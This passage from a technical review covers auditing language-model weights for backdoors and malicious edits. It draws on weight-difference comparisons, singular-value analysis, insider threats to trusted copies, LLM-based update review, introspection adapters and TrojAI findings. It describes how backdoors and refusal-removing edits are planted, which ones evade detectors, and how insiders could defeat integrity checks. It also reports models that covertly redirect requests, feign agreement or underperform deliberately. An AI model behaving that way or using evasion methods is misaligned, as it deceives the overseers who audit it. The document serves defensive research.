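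Singular values measure how far the changes line up. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where the $u_i$ have length one and are at right angles to each other, and so are the $v_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strength of each term, and their squares add up to the square of the total norm. A rank-one edit on its own has a single non-zero singular value, equal to its norm.

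*Watch the Weights* (2025) shows how much subtracting the base model's weights can matter. Its method finds the leading singular directions and flags prompts whose activations align unusually well with them. On five models backdoored through poisoned training, the method detected every backdoor perfectly when it used weight differences. With the suspect models' weights alone, it still worked perfectly on two of the five. On the worst of the other three, it did no better than chance, flagging 6.7% of prompts in the backdoor test and 9.7% of the ordinary prompts used for calibration. The researchers suspect that noise left over from the random starting weights hid the signal.

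### A worked example

Suppose legitimate training has changed every entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by an independent random amount, with mean zero and standard deviation $s = 0.0001$. With $n = 4{,}096$, the total norm of these changes and their largest singular value are about

$$s\,n \approx 0.41 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2s\sqrt{n} \approx 0.013.$$

The second formula is a standard result about random matrices. Random changes favour no direction, so they spread over thousands of singular values, none of which becomes large.

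Now suppose someone adds a rank-one edit with a norm of 0.1. Because the edit is unrelated to the random changes, the squares of the norms add:

$$\sqrt{0.41^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.42.$$

The edit raises the total norm by about 3%. An auditor would find that suspicious only if they knew very precisely how large the legitimate change should be. But the edit has a singular value of about 0.1, roughly eight times the largest singular value of the random changes.

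Whether the edit also stands out in individual neurons depends on how it is spread over the matrix. In a feed-forward output matrix, each column is one neuron's writing vector. The random changes alter every column by about 0.0064, with little variation. An edit that changes one column by 0.1 makes that column's change about 16 times the typical size, but the same edit spread evenly over all the columns makes each column's change only 3% larger.

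| Changes to the matrix | Total norm | Largest change to a column | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes only | 0.41 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Random changes plus an edit spread over all columns | 0.42 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| Random changes plus an edit to one column | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An auditor should therefore calculate both the change per neuron and the singular values. The singular values also have a sensitivity limit. In this example, an auditor could not use them to distinguish an edit with a norm below about $s\sqrt{n}$, or 0.0064, from the random changes.

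Keeping intermediate checkpoints makes the comparison more sensitive. If training took place in ten equal stages with independent changes, the largest random singular value in each stage would be about 0.004. An edit made during one stage would keep its full norm of 0.1, about 25 times that value. Storage limits how much can be kept. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, expect that a full record of every training step, including weights, gradients and data, would create major storage bottlenecks. Saving a few dozen checkpoints takes much less space and gives part of the benefit.

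### Why real fine-tuning blurs the contrast

Real fine-tuning pushes the weights repeatedly in the same few directions, rather than at random, because its examples have a lot in common. LoRA, the most popular lightweight method, guarantees this by leaving the original matrices unchanged and training a small add-on whose effect on each matrix has low rank.

Suppose that the legitimate change in the worked example still has a norm of 0.41 but falls equally on 16 directions. Each of those directions then has a singular value of

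$$\frac{0.41}{\sqrt{16}} \approx 0.10,$$

and an edit with a norm of 0.1 looks like a seventeenth direction of an ordinary update. A large singular value in a fine-tuned model is normal, and an auditor who treated each one as evidence of tampering would raise false alarms constantly.

The auditor needs a set of innocent fine-tunes of the same base to learn what an ordinary difference looks like. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that even these must be compared with care, because the size of the difference depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Its detector at first flagged two of six clean models. After the researchers rescaled each model's changes to the median norm of the clean models, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the run. The correction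 is sensible, but zero false alarms on six models is still consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. The threshold for one model family, Qwen, was based on a single clean model.

Clean fine-tunes on unrelated data may not be adequate controls either. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B by fine-tuning. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Using these controls, they found that two results were not detections, although they had looked like detections when the suspect was compared only with its base. In one, the method ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which had learned to recognise the phrase but did nothing harmful when it appeared.

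Subtraction also works only if the neurons are in the same order in both copies. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum over neurons, so shuffling them consistently doesn't change the model's behaviour. But subtraction then compares mismatched neurons, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this hid their backdoors from the weight-based methods. An auditor can still tell that something is wrong, because the difference becomes enormous and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder neurons. They can then match the neurons by the similarity of their vectors and subtract again.

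### Quantized and merged models

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a limited set of values, and the rounding errors act much like random changes. Suppose the weights in the worked example lie between −0.05 and 0.05. Rounding them to 256 evenly spaced values, as a simple 8-bit scheme would, adds errors about as large as the random changes in that example, and the rank-one edit still stands out. With 4 bits, which allow only 16 values, the errors are about 17 times larger. Their largest singular value is then about 0.25, so they hide an edit with a norm of 0.1. Practical schemes reduce the errors by choosing the spacing separately for small groups of weights, but the remaining errors can still hide a small edit.

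The better approach is to repeat the conversion. If the supplier discloses the software version, the settings and any data used in the conversion, the auditor can quantize the trusted copy in the same way and compare the result with the supplier's model. When the process is deterministic, an unedited model will match bit for bit. In the 4-bit example, if the rank-one edit were spread evenly over the matrix, it would push about 61,000 of the 16.8 million entries to a neighbouring value. Those changes are hard to find by comparing the supplier's model with the unquantized original, but easy to find by comparing the two quantized versions, because no entries should differ.

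Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models, for example by averaging them. The merged model's difference from the base therefore mixes the changes from all the source models, and averaging two models halves an edit that only one of them contained. Here too the auditor should ask for the source models and the merge method, repeat the merge, and look for any remaining difference from the supplied model. Each source model also needs its own comparison with the base, because an edit already present in one of them would carry through the repeated merge and leave no such difference. LoRA add-ons are simpler if the supplier ships them separately, because the auditor can check the base model by its hash and the add-on then accounts for the entire weight difference.

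### Microsoft's advice

Microsoft's security team advises organisations to compare a model's weights with those of the base model it supposedly came from, both before they deploy it and whenever they update it. Pogorelec reports that this is because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, whereas implanting neurons usually makes large changes to only a few weight vectors.

Fine-tuning concentrates in a few directions, but even a LoRA update with 16 directions can change nearly every neuron slightly. In the worked example, the typical column changes by about 0.0064 whether the legitimate update is random or confined to 16 directions, so a neuron that someone has rewritten by 0.1 still stands out. The change per neuron is therefore a more robust measure than the largest singular value for detecting edits to a few neurons.

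Zeng and colleagues wrote this advice for the Lazarus edit, and it suits other edits less well. Removing a refusal direction changes many matrices and may not make any single neuron stand out. However, every affected matrix loses the same output direction. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.016, so finding nearly the same direction in layer after layer is strong evidence that the changes have a common purpose.

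The 91.4% detection rate that Zeng and colleagues report is for a detector that works without a trusted copy, so it does not measure how well the recommended comparison works. In a Microsoft blog post that Pogorelec quotes, their co-author Dimitris Papailiopoulos said that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt. The mathematical case for comparison is strong, but there is still no large test of it on fine-tuned, quantized and merged models with and without small edits.

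### When an insider controls the evidence

These comparisons assume that the auditor can rely on the trusted copy, but an insider may be able to undermine that. Someone who can write to both the archive and the release checkpoint can put the same edit in each, so the weight difference will be zero. Someone who holds the signing key can give an edited model a valid signature. Someone who runs an authorised update can include an edit in it, and reviewers will approve the result because they expect the weights to change.

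People who can write to the release checkpoint should not be able to alter the archived trusted copy or the record of its hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage for training data, and it would suit archived checkpoints equally well. Archiving the copy early also helps, because an edit can be in both copies only if the insider made it before the copy was archived or had access to the archive.

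Two-person approval makes it harder to misuse a signing key or a release process. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each deployment and someone independent to confirm that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. The second person adds little protection if they only read the first person's summary. They need to fetch the trusted copy themselves and run the comparison on a machine the first person does not control.

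Logs can help detect changes that get past an approval process. Banerjee and Aarne ask developers to record who approved a deployment, what tests took place and how the model was meant to behave. A log of writes to the weights should also record the hash before and after each write. If the hash after one write does not match the hash before the next, someone changed the checkpoint outside the logged process. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes Rekor, a public log of signing events that anyone can use to check a signature. A company can monitor this log to detect unauthorised use of its signing identity, but the log does not prevent that use.

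A check at download or release can miss later changes. Zeng and colleagues call for further integrity checks after a model arrives, and Banerjee and Aarne propose regularly comparing the running model's hash with a reference. This is harder than hashing a file, because servers often convert or divide the weights when they load them, so the developer needs a reference hash for the loaded form. An intruder who controls the server could also make it report the expected hash while running altered weights, so Banerjee and Aarne would prefer a hardware-enforced channel for the check.

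The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI models, asks signatories to keep a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. They are also asked to explicitly authorise the people and software with access, review that access at least every six months, and run background checks on anyone who has or might reasonably obtain read or write access. These measures are useful against tampering, but most of the code's measures for weights are meant to prevent theft. In its list of insider measures, the only one aimed at sabotage is checking the training data for signs of tampering. The list does not include two-person approval of changes to the weights or comparison with a reference copy.

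The research literature has a similar gap. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels. Banerjee and Aarne describe it as a framework for keeping weights secret, and they found no equivalent for keeping weights unaltered. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) partly fills the gap with a data centre design that protects both the secrecy and the integrity of trained models against the most capable states. The design relies on strict separation between parts of the system and on links that physically carry data in only one direction. But such a data centre would give the same protection to a model that someone had edited before delivery.

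Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to weights a lower priority than poisoned training data because, they argue, such changes leave clear traces. Their examples are setting many weights to zero and adding random noise, which damages the model enough for developers to notice. The Lazarus edit, which Microsoft published months later, does neither, and it barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Banerjee and Aarne's assessment holds for crude sabotage, but it is too optimistic about small edits unless the developer compares the weights with a trusted copy.

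Senior staff are particularly hard to guard against. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. A two-person rule gives little protection if one person can fire the other. It would help if an outside party held the archived copy or its hash, because management could not then quietly replace it.

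The authorised update is the hardest case to control, because an insider's edit can pass through the approved process even when custody, signatures and logs work as intended. Repeating the training would show whether the update had been altered if training were deterministic, but it usually isn't, so even a repeat without tampering gives different weights. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training runs that others can reproduce exactly. Until developers have such runs, an auditor who finds an unusual change in an authorised update will have to work out what the change does.

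## Working out what a weight difference does

Suppose a developer asks a supplier to remove knowledge about biological weapons from a model. The auditor subtracts the trusted copy's weights from the edited model's and finds large changes in three neighbouring layers. An honest unlearning run would leave changes like these, but so would one that also made the model more positive in tone, a side effect that Dang, Nguyen and colleagues produced on purpose. Because an authorised edit can have the same norms and singular values as a malicious one, the auditor has to find out what the change does and compare that with what the developer requested.

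Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, calls this task update review. The reviewer has a trusted base model, a modified version and a brief, which is a short statement of what the modification should change. They have to decide whether the modified version does anything relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover. The same change can pass under one brief and fail under another. For example, a company moving to a new internal domain may want its coding model to write the new web addresses. If the company didn't ask for this, the same change could send its data to a stranger.

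### Projecting a change onto the vocabulary

A direction in a weight difference is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret, but projecting it onto the vocabulary turns it into a list of words. A model's last matrix, $E$, has one row $e_t$ for each token $t$, and the model scores each token by taking the dot product of its row with the final residual stream. An auditor can score tokens against any other direction in the residual stream in the same way.

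The auditor begins by choosing a direction $u$ that the changed weights write. The leading singular vectors $u_i$ of the weight difference are natural candidates, and so are the changes to individual neurons' writing vectors. The auditor then scores $u$ against every token and standardises the scores:

$$s_t = e_t \cdot (g \odot u), \qquad z_t = \frac{s_t - \bar{s}}{\mathrm{sd}(s)}.$$

Here $g$ is the vector of scaling factors from the model's final normalisation step, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\mathrm{sd}(s)$ are computed over the whole vocabulary, so a token with $z_t = 5$ scores five standard deviations above the mean.

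Some token always scores high by chance. Gemma 3, the model family Bulut studied, has 262,144 tokens, and the highest $z_t$ for a random direction is about 4.7. Ordinary fine-tuning also pushes weights towards particular tokens, mostly punctuation and fragments of code. The auditor therefore repeats the calculation on several clean fine-tunes of the same base model and discounts tokens that score high there too.

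The method has three limitations. A high score means that the change concerns a token, but not whether it makes the token more or less likely, because the singular vectors $u$ and $-u$ describe the same component. The calculation also leaves out every layer after the changed one, so it is more reliable for changes to late layers than to early ones. Finally, one singular component of an edited matrix may contain information about several facts, according to *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026).

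Leading singular vectors can also miss most of a change. In three models that Bulut used to develop the method, the top 16 vectors accounted for 15% to 19% of the squared norm of the change to the feed-forward output matrix in the median layer. Bulut therefore added a second calculation that uses the whole change to one block.

### From "test" to "invalid"

Bulut's main backdoor affects a model that writes code for web requests. When the prompt includes the trigger, the code contacts an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the requested one ending in ".test". Nobody can register either kind of address, which kept the experiment safe.

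To look for the effect without knowing the trigger, a script takes the 115 distinct tokens in the reference answers to six ordinary tasks. For each token $a$, it feeds the token's embedding $x_a$ to the last feed-forward block of both models and subtracts the outputs:

$$d_a = \mathrm{FF}_{\text{suspect}}(x_a) - \mathrm{FF}_{\text{trusted}}(x_a).$$

It then scores $d_a$ against the vocabulary as before. Only the final normalisation and $E$ come after this block, so a positive score now means that the change raises the token. The script never runs any text through either model. These are three of the rows that it produced for one backdoored model:

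| Token fed in | Tokens raised most, with $z_t$ | Distance from clean fine-tunes | Clean fine-tunes with the same top token among their top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| "test" | "invalid" 9.0, then four other forms of the word, 6.8 to 4.6 | 9.9 | 0 of 22 |
| "," | " <=" 5.5, "<=" 5.1, "++)" 5.1 | 6.5 | 0 of 22 |
| "Session" | " invalid" 5.3, " corresponding" 5.2, " return" 4.6 | 6.1 | 0 of 22 |

Every address in the example tasks ends in "test". Gemma 3 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score possible next tokens, so the embedding of "test" can represent a position where the model has just read "test" or is about to write it. The first row therefore suggests that where the base model would write "test", the fine-tuned model is more likely to write "invalid".

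The numbers alone would not have exposed the backdoor. The third column measures how far the top token's score lies from its average in 22 clean fine-tunes, in units of their spread. When Bulut compared the clean fine-tunes with each other in the same way, their top rows had values between 5.8 and 14.2, so 9.9 is unremarkable. The comma row is also absent from all 22 clean models, yet it means nothing. The first row is suspicious because it contains five forms of one word at the point where an address ends. Recognising that requires knowing what the model is for, and Bulut used an LLM to do this.

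### What the LLM auditor found

Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a model with 270 million weights, 1,520 times and kept the 1,462 versions that behaved as intended. The script condensed each weight difference into one page of 80 rows. Half the rows came from singular vectors and individual neurons, and the other half were like the rows above. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the page, the brief and the six tasks, and estimated the probability that the fine-tuned model did something relevant to security beyond the brief. An estimate above 50% counted as a flag.

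The LLM auditor flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes (85%) and described the change of address correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%), so its false alarm rate is below 4.1% at 95% confidence. It did worst on backdoors trained with the smallest share of poisoned examples, finding 11 of 16.

Two controls suggest that the auditor was using the evidence. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, the auditor flagged none of the 47 models. When Bulut deleted the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. The auditor's verdicts also depended on the brief. It flagged one of the 47 when the brief allowed a redirect to ".invalid", but 42 when the brief allowed a redirect to some other domain.

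The page cannot show the trigger, so a model that changes addresses only in response to a secret phrase looks the same as one that always changes them. All 47 models needed the phrase, and the auditor accepted 46 of them once the brief allowed the destination. A brief should therefore specify when a change applies as well as what it is, and the auditor needs another test to check the condition.

Most of this success comes from the information on the page rather than from the LLM reading it. A short script that looked for a new word at the end of an address also found 40 of the 47, although it flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Across all the test conditions, balanced accuracy was 92.8% for the LLM and 88.8% for the script, a difference that was not statistically significant. One advantage of an LLM is that it can read a brief in plain language. The script's threshold also failed on a model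 with one billion weights, flagging 17 of 27 clean fine-tunes. The LLM, with its prompt unchanged, flagged none of those 27 and all nine backdoored ones.

Performance fell quickly on backdoors that Bulut had not designed the page for:

| Hidden change | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" (main backdoor) | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a destination not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
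| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the address | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another LLM | 2 of 16 |

The method seems to work when a backdoor replaces one whole token with another at a position the page covers. The auditor also flagged none of the 16 models that had a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable. That is encouraging, but with only 16 models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 17% (at 95% confidence).

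### Running both models finds more

Bulut also tried an alternative that runs the models but takes little compute. The trusted and suspect models each read the six tasks with their reference answers, twelve runs in all, and a script listed the tokens that the suspect model made at least twice as likely as the trusted model did. None of the tasks contained the trigger. GPT-6 Astra then read this list in place of the weight page.

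| Evidence the LLM auditor read | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Clean LoRA adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page computed from the weights | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 48 |
| Page made by running both models | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 48 |

The comparison worked because, even without the trigger, the backdoored models gave "invalid" a higher probability than the base model did, though they still wrote the right address. The comparison's advantage over the weight page could be chance on full fine-tunes ($p = 0.07$), but not on the adapters.

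The result of 0 of 48 mostly reflects what was on the page. Bulut's adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last feed-forward block was the same in both models and half of the page was empty. The other half listed a form of "invalid" for seven of the 48 adapters, but the auditor flagged none of those seven. Other methods do find traces in adapters. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* flags adapters whose singular values have an unusual distribution, without running the model. But such a flag doesn't indicate what the adapter does, so it can't show whether somebody asked for the change.

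### Why a clean control matters

The study grew out of a smaller experiment in which Bulut gave an LLM the raw weights and let it write its own analysis code. The LLM compared 17 pairs of fine-tunes of the 270M model, one backdoored and one clean, and picked the backdoored one every time. Random guessing would get all 17 right about once in 131,000 attempts. When the LLM judged one model at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models and none of 21 clean ones.

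When the LLM examined single models, it often noticed the changed output but did not call it a backdoor unless it also found the trigger. With a pair, it only had to decide which change was odder. Auditors rarely receive a clean twin of the model under review, so the 17 of 17 result is a poor guide to what they can achieve. They can get part of the benefit of a twin by fine-tuning the base model themselves, which is how Bulut made the 22 clean models for the "test" row.

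Snigdha Khilar measured how much such controls contribute in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Khilar's method looks for the tokens that the changed weights respond to, while Bulut's page shows what those weights write. In a rank-one edit $uv^\top$, Khilar's method examines $v$, which carries the trigger, and Bulut's examines $u$, which carries the payload.

For each token $k$, Khilar takes the vector $x_k$ that a layer typically receives when the model reads that token. The trusted base model supplies these vectors, so the suspect never has to run. Multiplying $x_k$ by the weight difference shows how strongly the change acts on the token:

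$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ come from applying the same calculation to clean fine-tunes. The method averages $\sigma(k)$ over the matrices that read the residual stream at each point in the early layers, then keeps each token's highest $z(k)$.

The method depends on the second step, which standardises the scores. Fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same directions whatever their training data, and the raw rankings of two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. A token's place at the top of the raw ranking therefore reflects the base model more than the suspect. On three backdoors where Khilar tried both scores, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did. Five clean fine-tunes and one further reference model were enough,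 and they did not need to share the suspect's task.

Khilar's backdoors made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Training also included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but led to honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting that some phrase was special. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked candidate was a piece of the real trigger. Both models have fewer than half a billion weights and vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Attackers who knew the method defeated it by training their backdoors to evade it.

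The trace was correlated with the backdoor but wasn't its mechanism. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked on 97% of prompts. In another model, the trigger still ranked first even though the backdoor had stopped working. An auditor who finds a suspicious token this way should therefore test it on the running model before drawing conclusions. The auditor also can't assume that resetting the matrices that revealed the token will remove the backdoor.

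### Making the model describe its own change

Lists of tokens still need interpretation. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how it has changed. They first fine-tune many copies $M_i$ of one base model, each with a known behaviour $y_i$. They then train a single LoRA adapter $A$ to work with all of them, by minimising

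$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q).$$

Here $q$ is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and $M_i \oplus A$ is the fine-tuned model with the adapter attached. The base model and the question are the same throughout, so the adapter can only lower this loss by using the differences between the copies. An auditor then attaches the adapter to an unfamiliar fine-tune of the same base model and asks the same question.

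In the main test, each fine-tuned model had a favourite topic that it mentioned only when a trigger was present. The team trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others, without supplying the triggers. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. The adapter averaged 4.76 on Qwen3-4B. Asking the model directly scored 1.21, and having another LLM guess from the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did similarly well with two kinds of trigger absent from its training.

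A second adapter learned to summarise the news stories on which a model had been fine-tuned, and scored 4.22. The topic adapter was trained only on rank-one weight changes, but it also worked on higher-rank ones. On full fine-tunes, it did well with Gemma3-4B but noticeably worse with Qwen3-4B.

Neither adapter helped on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news stories and the news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics, about the same as asking the model directly. This is a serious limitation because an auditor doesn't know what kind of hidden behaviour to expect.

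Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the trigger, but it failed on all 100 test models for each of five base models. They suggest that naming a trigger may be inherently harder than naming a behaviour. For example, a program that prints "yes" for one secret password may store only the password's hash, so someone reading the code can see what it prints but not what to type. Khilar's 14 successes show that triggers are not always so well hidden, though the models, triggers and methods all differed from Goel's.

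In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on a wider range of behaviours, spanning eight categories, and moved to Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concerning behaviours and were trained to deny them. An AI agent using the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, against 53% with the next-best tool. The agent could make ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success.

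The adapter also caught some fine-tunes that had learned to answer harmful requests written in cipher. For seven of nine ciphers, it identified at least once that the model had stopped refusing, but its reports never mentioned the cipher. An auditor with such a report would know about the harmful behaviour but would still have to find what triggers it.

The main problem is that the adapter often attributes behaviours from its own training set to models that don't have them, as Shenoy and colleagues report. It described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about two models that deliberately underperform in tests, and in 15.8% of its answers about other models that don't. A single alarming answer from such an adapter is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

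One of their experiments is relevant to cases where an insider has also altered the trusted copy. They built each of two behaviours into the base model before training the adapter, so subtraction would not have revealed it. With the adapter, 8% and 10% of answers still reported the behaviour, compared with 22% and 26% when it was added later.

These adapters rely on the suspect model to produce the description. *LoRAcles* instead trains separate language models to take a LoRA adapter's weights as input and answer questions about the adapter, and reports state-of-the-art results on AuditBench. The method used to train the hidden behaviour can matter more than the choice of auditing tool. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* describes a simple technique that reduces each weight difference to its largest singular component. On AuditBench, it succeeded 85% to 98% of the time for models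 trained on synthetic documents, but only 18% to 38% of the time for models trained on example conversations.

### How far this carries over to direct edits

If two ways of fine-tuning can differ that much, success on fine-tuned backdoors is weak evidence about directly edited weights. Neither Bulut nor Khilar tested a direct edit, and the self-describing adapters were trained only on fine-tuned models.

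Fact edits are the best-studied exception. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, recover the subject of an edit from the weight difference. A ROME edit has the form $\Delta W = uv^\top$ with $v = C^{-1}k$, where $k$ is the input that stands for the subject and $C$ summarises ordinary inputs. Multiplying by $C$, which is symmetric, gives

$$\Delta W\, C = u k^\top.$$

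Every row of this product is a multiple of $k$. The auditor can run the trusted copy on a list of candidate subjects, record the vector for each, and find the one most nearly parallel to the rows. The wording of the prompt hardly matters, because the vector depends mostly on the subject.

The same idea works for methods that insert many facts at once. With 10 to 100 edits in a batch, Sun and colleagues recovered 93% to 100% of the subjects on average in three models with six to eight billion weights. Identifying what the edits had changed about each subject was harder. They ranked questions by how much more certain the edited model was than the original. The right question ranked first in 35% to 57% of cases on one benchmark and 4% to 40% on another.

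Sun and colleagues present this mainly as a privacy risk, but they also propose that regulators use it to confirm that an update contains only the claimed corrections. An auditor could start by comparing the rank of the weight difference with the number of declared corrections, since in these methods the rank equals the number of edited facts. If a supplier declares 50 corrections but the difference has 51 singular values clearly above rounding error, the auditor has reason to ask the supplier about the extra one. Nobody has tested how well such a check would expose an undeclared edit in a batch of legitimate ones. It also assumes that the editor used a standard method and that the auditor's list contains the right subject, which is unlikely if the subject is a secret trigger.

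The answer that an edit inserts can also be recovered from the weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained part of a model to name the inserted answer, given only the edited matrix. After training on 600 known edits, it was right 88% to 99% of the time across four models, and at least 85% of the time on kinds of fact absent from its training. They attribute this mainly to the edits making the new answer far more probable than a normal fact. The edits inserted plain false facts, not backdoors with a separate trigger, and the answer might be harder to recover from a less forceful edit.

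For the other edits, the formulas suggest what an auditor should find, but the tests are mostly missing:

| Direct edit | What the weight difference should reveal | Test with a trusted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fact edit | The subject and the new answer | Sun and colleagues recovered subjects |
| A few rewritten neurons, as in the Lazarus edit | The tokens of the payload | None published |
| Removal of a refusal direction | The direction itself | None published on identifying its effect |
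| Steering edit with a trigger, as in SteerEdit | A direction related to refusal | None published |
| Unlearning | The erased topic | *Watch the Weights* matched topics, but did not test for an added hidden change |

Vocabulary projection should work well on the Lazarus edit. Subtracting the trusted copy would isolate the rewritten neurons, and because each one promotes a single token of the command, scoring the changes to their writing vectors should reveal the payload. Bulut's comparison of outputs may work less well, because it depends on the backdoor affecting outputs on ordinary text, and Zeng and colleagues' tuned edit barely changed the model's predictions on such text.

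An auditor can also recover a removed direction from the weight difference. The difference is $-r(r^\top W)$, so its only singular vector on the output side is $r$, up to sign. The auditor can compare $r$ with a refusal direction calculated from the trusted copy. A close match would show that the edit affected refusal, but a supplier may have permission to reduce unnecessary refusals, so the auditor then has to test whether removing $r$ from the trusted copy also weakens justified ones.

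If the supplier discloses the direction it removed, the auditor can repeat the edit on the trusted copy, as with quantization and merging, and check whether the result still differs from the delivered model. For the auditor to repeat a fact edit, the supplier would have to disclose the vectors $k$ and $t$ and the matrix $C$.

When unlearning is done by retraining, the auditor has no exact result to compare the edit with. The auditor could carry out the requested unlearning several times and use the results as clean controls, as Bulut and Khilar did with clean fine-tunes. It is an open question whether this would expose a second behaviour added in the same run, like those that Dang, Nguyen and colleagues produced. An authorised edit hides a malicious one best when both are made in the same unlearning run.

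## Inspecting the weights without a trusted copy

An auditor who has only the suspect checkpoint has nothing to subtract, so the original weights can drown out an edit. In the worked example of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-one edit with a norm of 0.1 stood far above the random training changes, whose largest singular value was 0.013. Suppose the original entries of that matrix have a standard deviation of 0.02. By the same formula, the matrix as a whole has a largest singular value of about

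$$2 \times 0.02 \times \sqrt{4096} = 2.56,$$

which is more than 25 times the norm of the edit. Trained matrices are less random than this and usually have even larger singular values. Measuring neurons one at a time doesn't help much either. If the whole edit falls on a single neuron's writing vector, the length of that vector goes from 1.28 to about 1.284.

An edit will only show up if it is large compared with the original weights or has a shape that is rare in ordinary weights. Fixed thresholds for what counts as rare work poorly because ordinary models differ so much. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that matrix rows in which at least 80% of the weights were smaller than 0.01 made up about 37.5% of all rows in Gemma-2-2B and 0.34% in Llama-3.2-3B. Auditors do better to compare each neuron with the others in its layer, or to train a classifier on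 many altered and unaltered models.

### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to find backdoors in trained models. In most of its rounds, research teams received a set of models labelled clean or backdoored and had to classify others they had not seen.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested whether backdoored models have larger weights, as they might because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. In a set of TrojAI image classifiers, the average norms of the clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that using them to classify a model was no better than guessing. A more flexible classifier that used the norm of every weight matrix separately was right 64% of the time. The norms therefore contain some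 information about the backdoor, but nobody could say why, and 64% is far too low for an audit.

Huster and colleagues then trained a classifier to find the pattern. They listed each model's weights in a fixed order, kept the 1,000 weights that individually best separated clean from backdoored models, and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. This worked well on many of the benchmarks, and was more reliable when all the models came from one base model and the researchers subtracted its weights first. In models trained from random starting weights, the neurons come in an arbitrary order, and the classifier's accuracy was sometimes hard to raise above chance until the researchers sorted the values within each matrix.

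The approach needs many labelled examples. Huster and colleagues used rounds with 120 to 288 training models each, and all but one round had at least 40 per architecture. Training that many backdoored versions of a large language model would be very expensive. Small weight edits cost far less, because a defender can make a hundred edited checkpoints from a few base models.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes weight analysis as fast, computationally efficient, and most effective on smaller models when reference sets are available. It performs much worse on large, complex architectures, because the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Moving a method from images to text also took the programme's teams significant work. The report describes large language models as an unsolved problem.

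That conclusion may be too pessimistic for edits to a few neurons. The TrojAI rounds mostly simulated an attacker who compromises the training pipeline, and training can spread a backdoor thinly over millions of weights. The Lazarus edit puts the whole backdoor into a few neurons in one layer, so each must have a strong effect.

### Five measurements for one kind of edit

Zeng and colleagues based their detector on this concentration. It examines only the last feed-forward block, where the Lazarus edit places its payload, and reduces the whole block to five numbers. Each gated neuron in the block has two reading vectors, the gate vector and the up vector, and one writing vector, the down vector.

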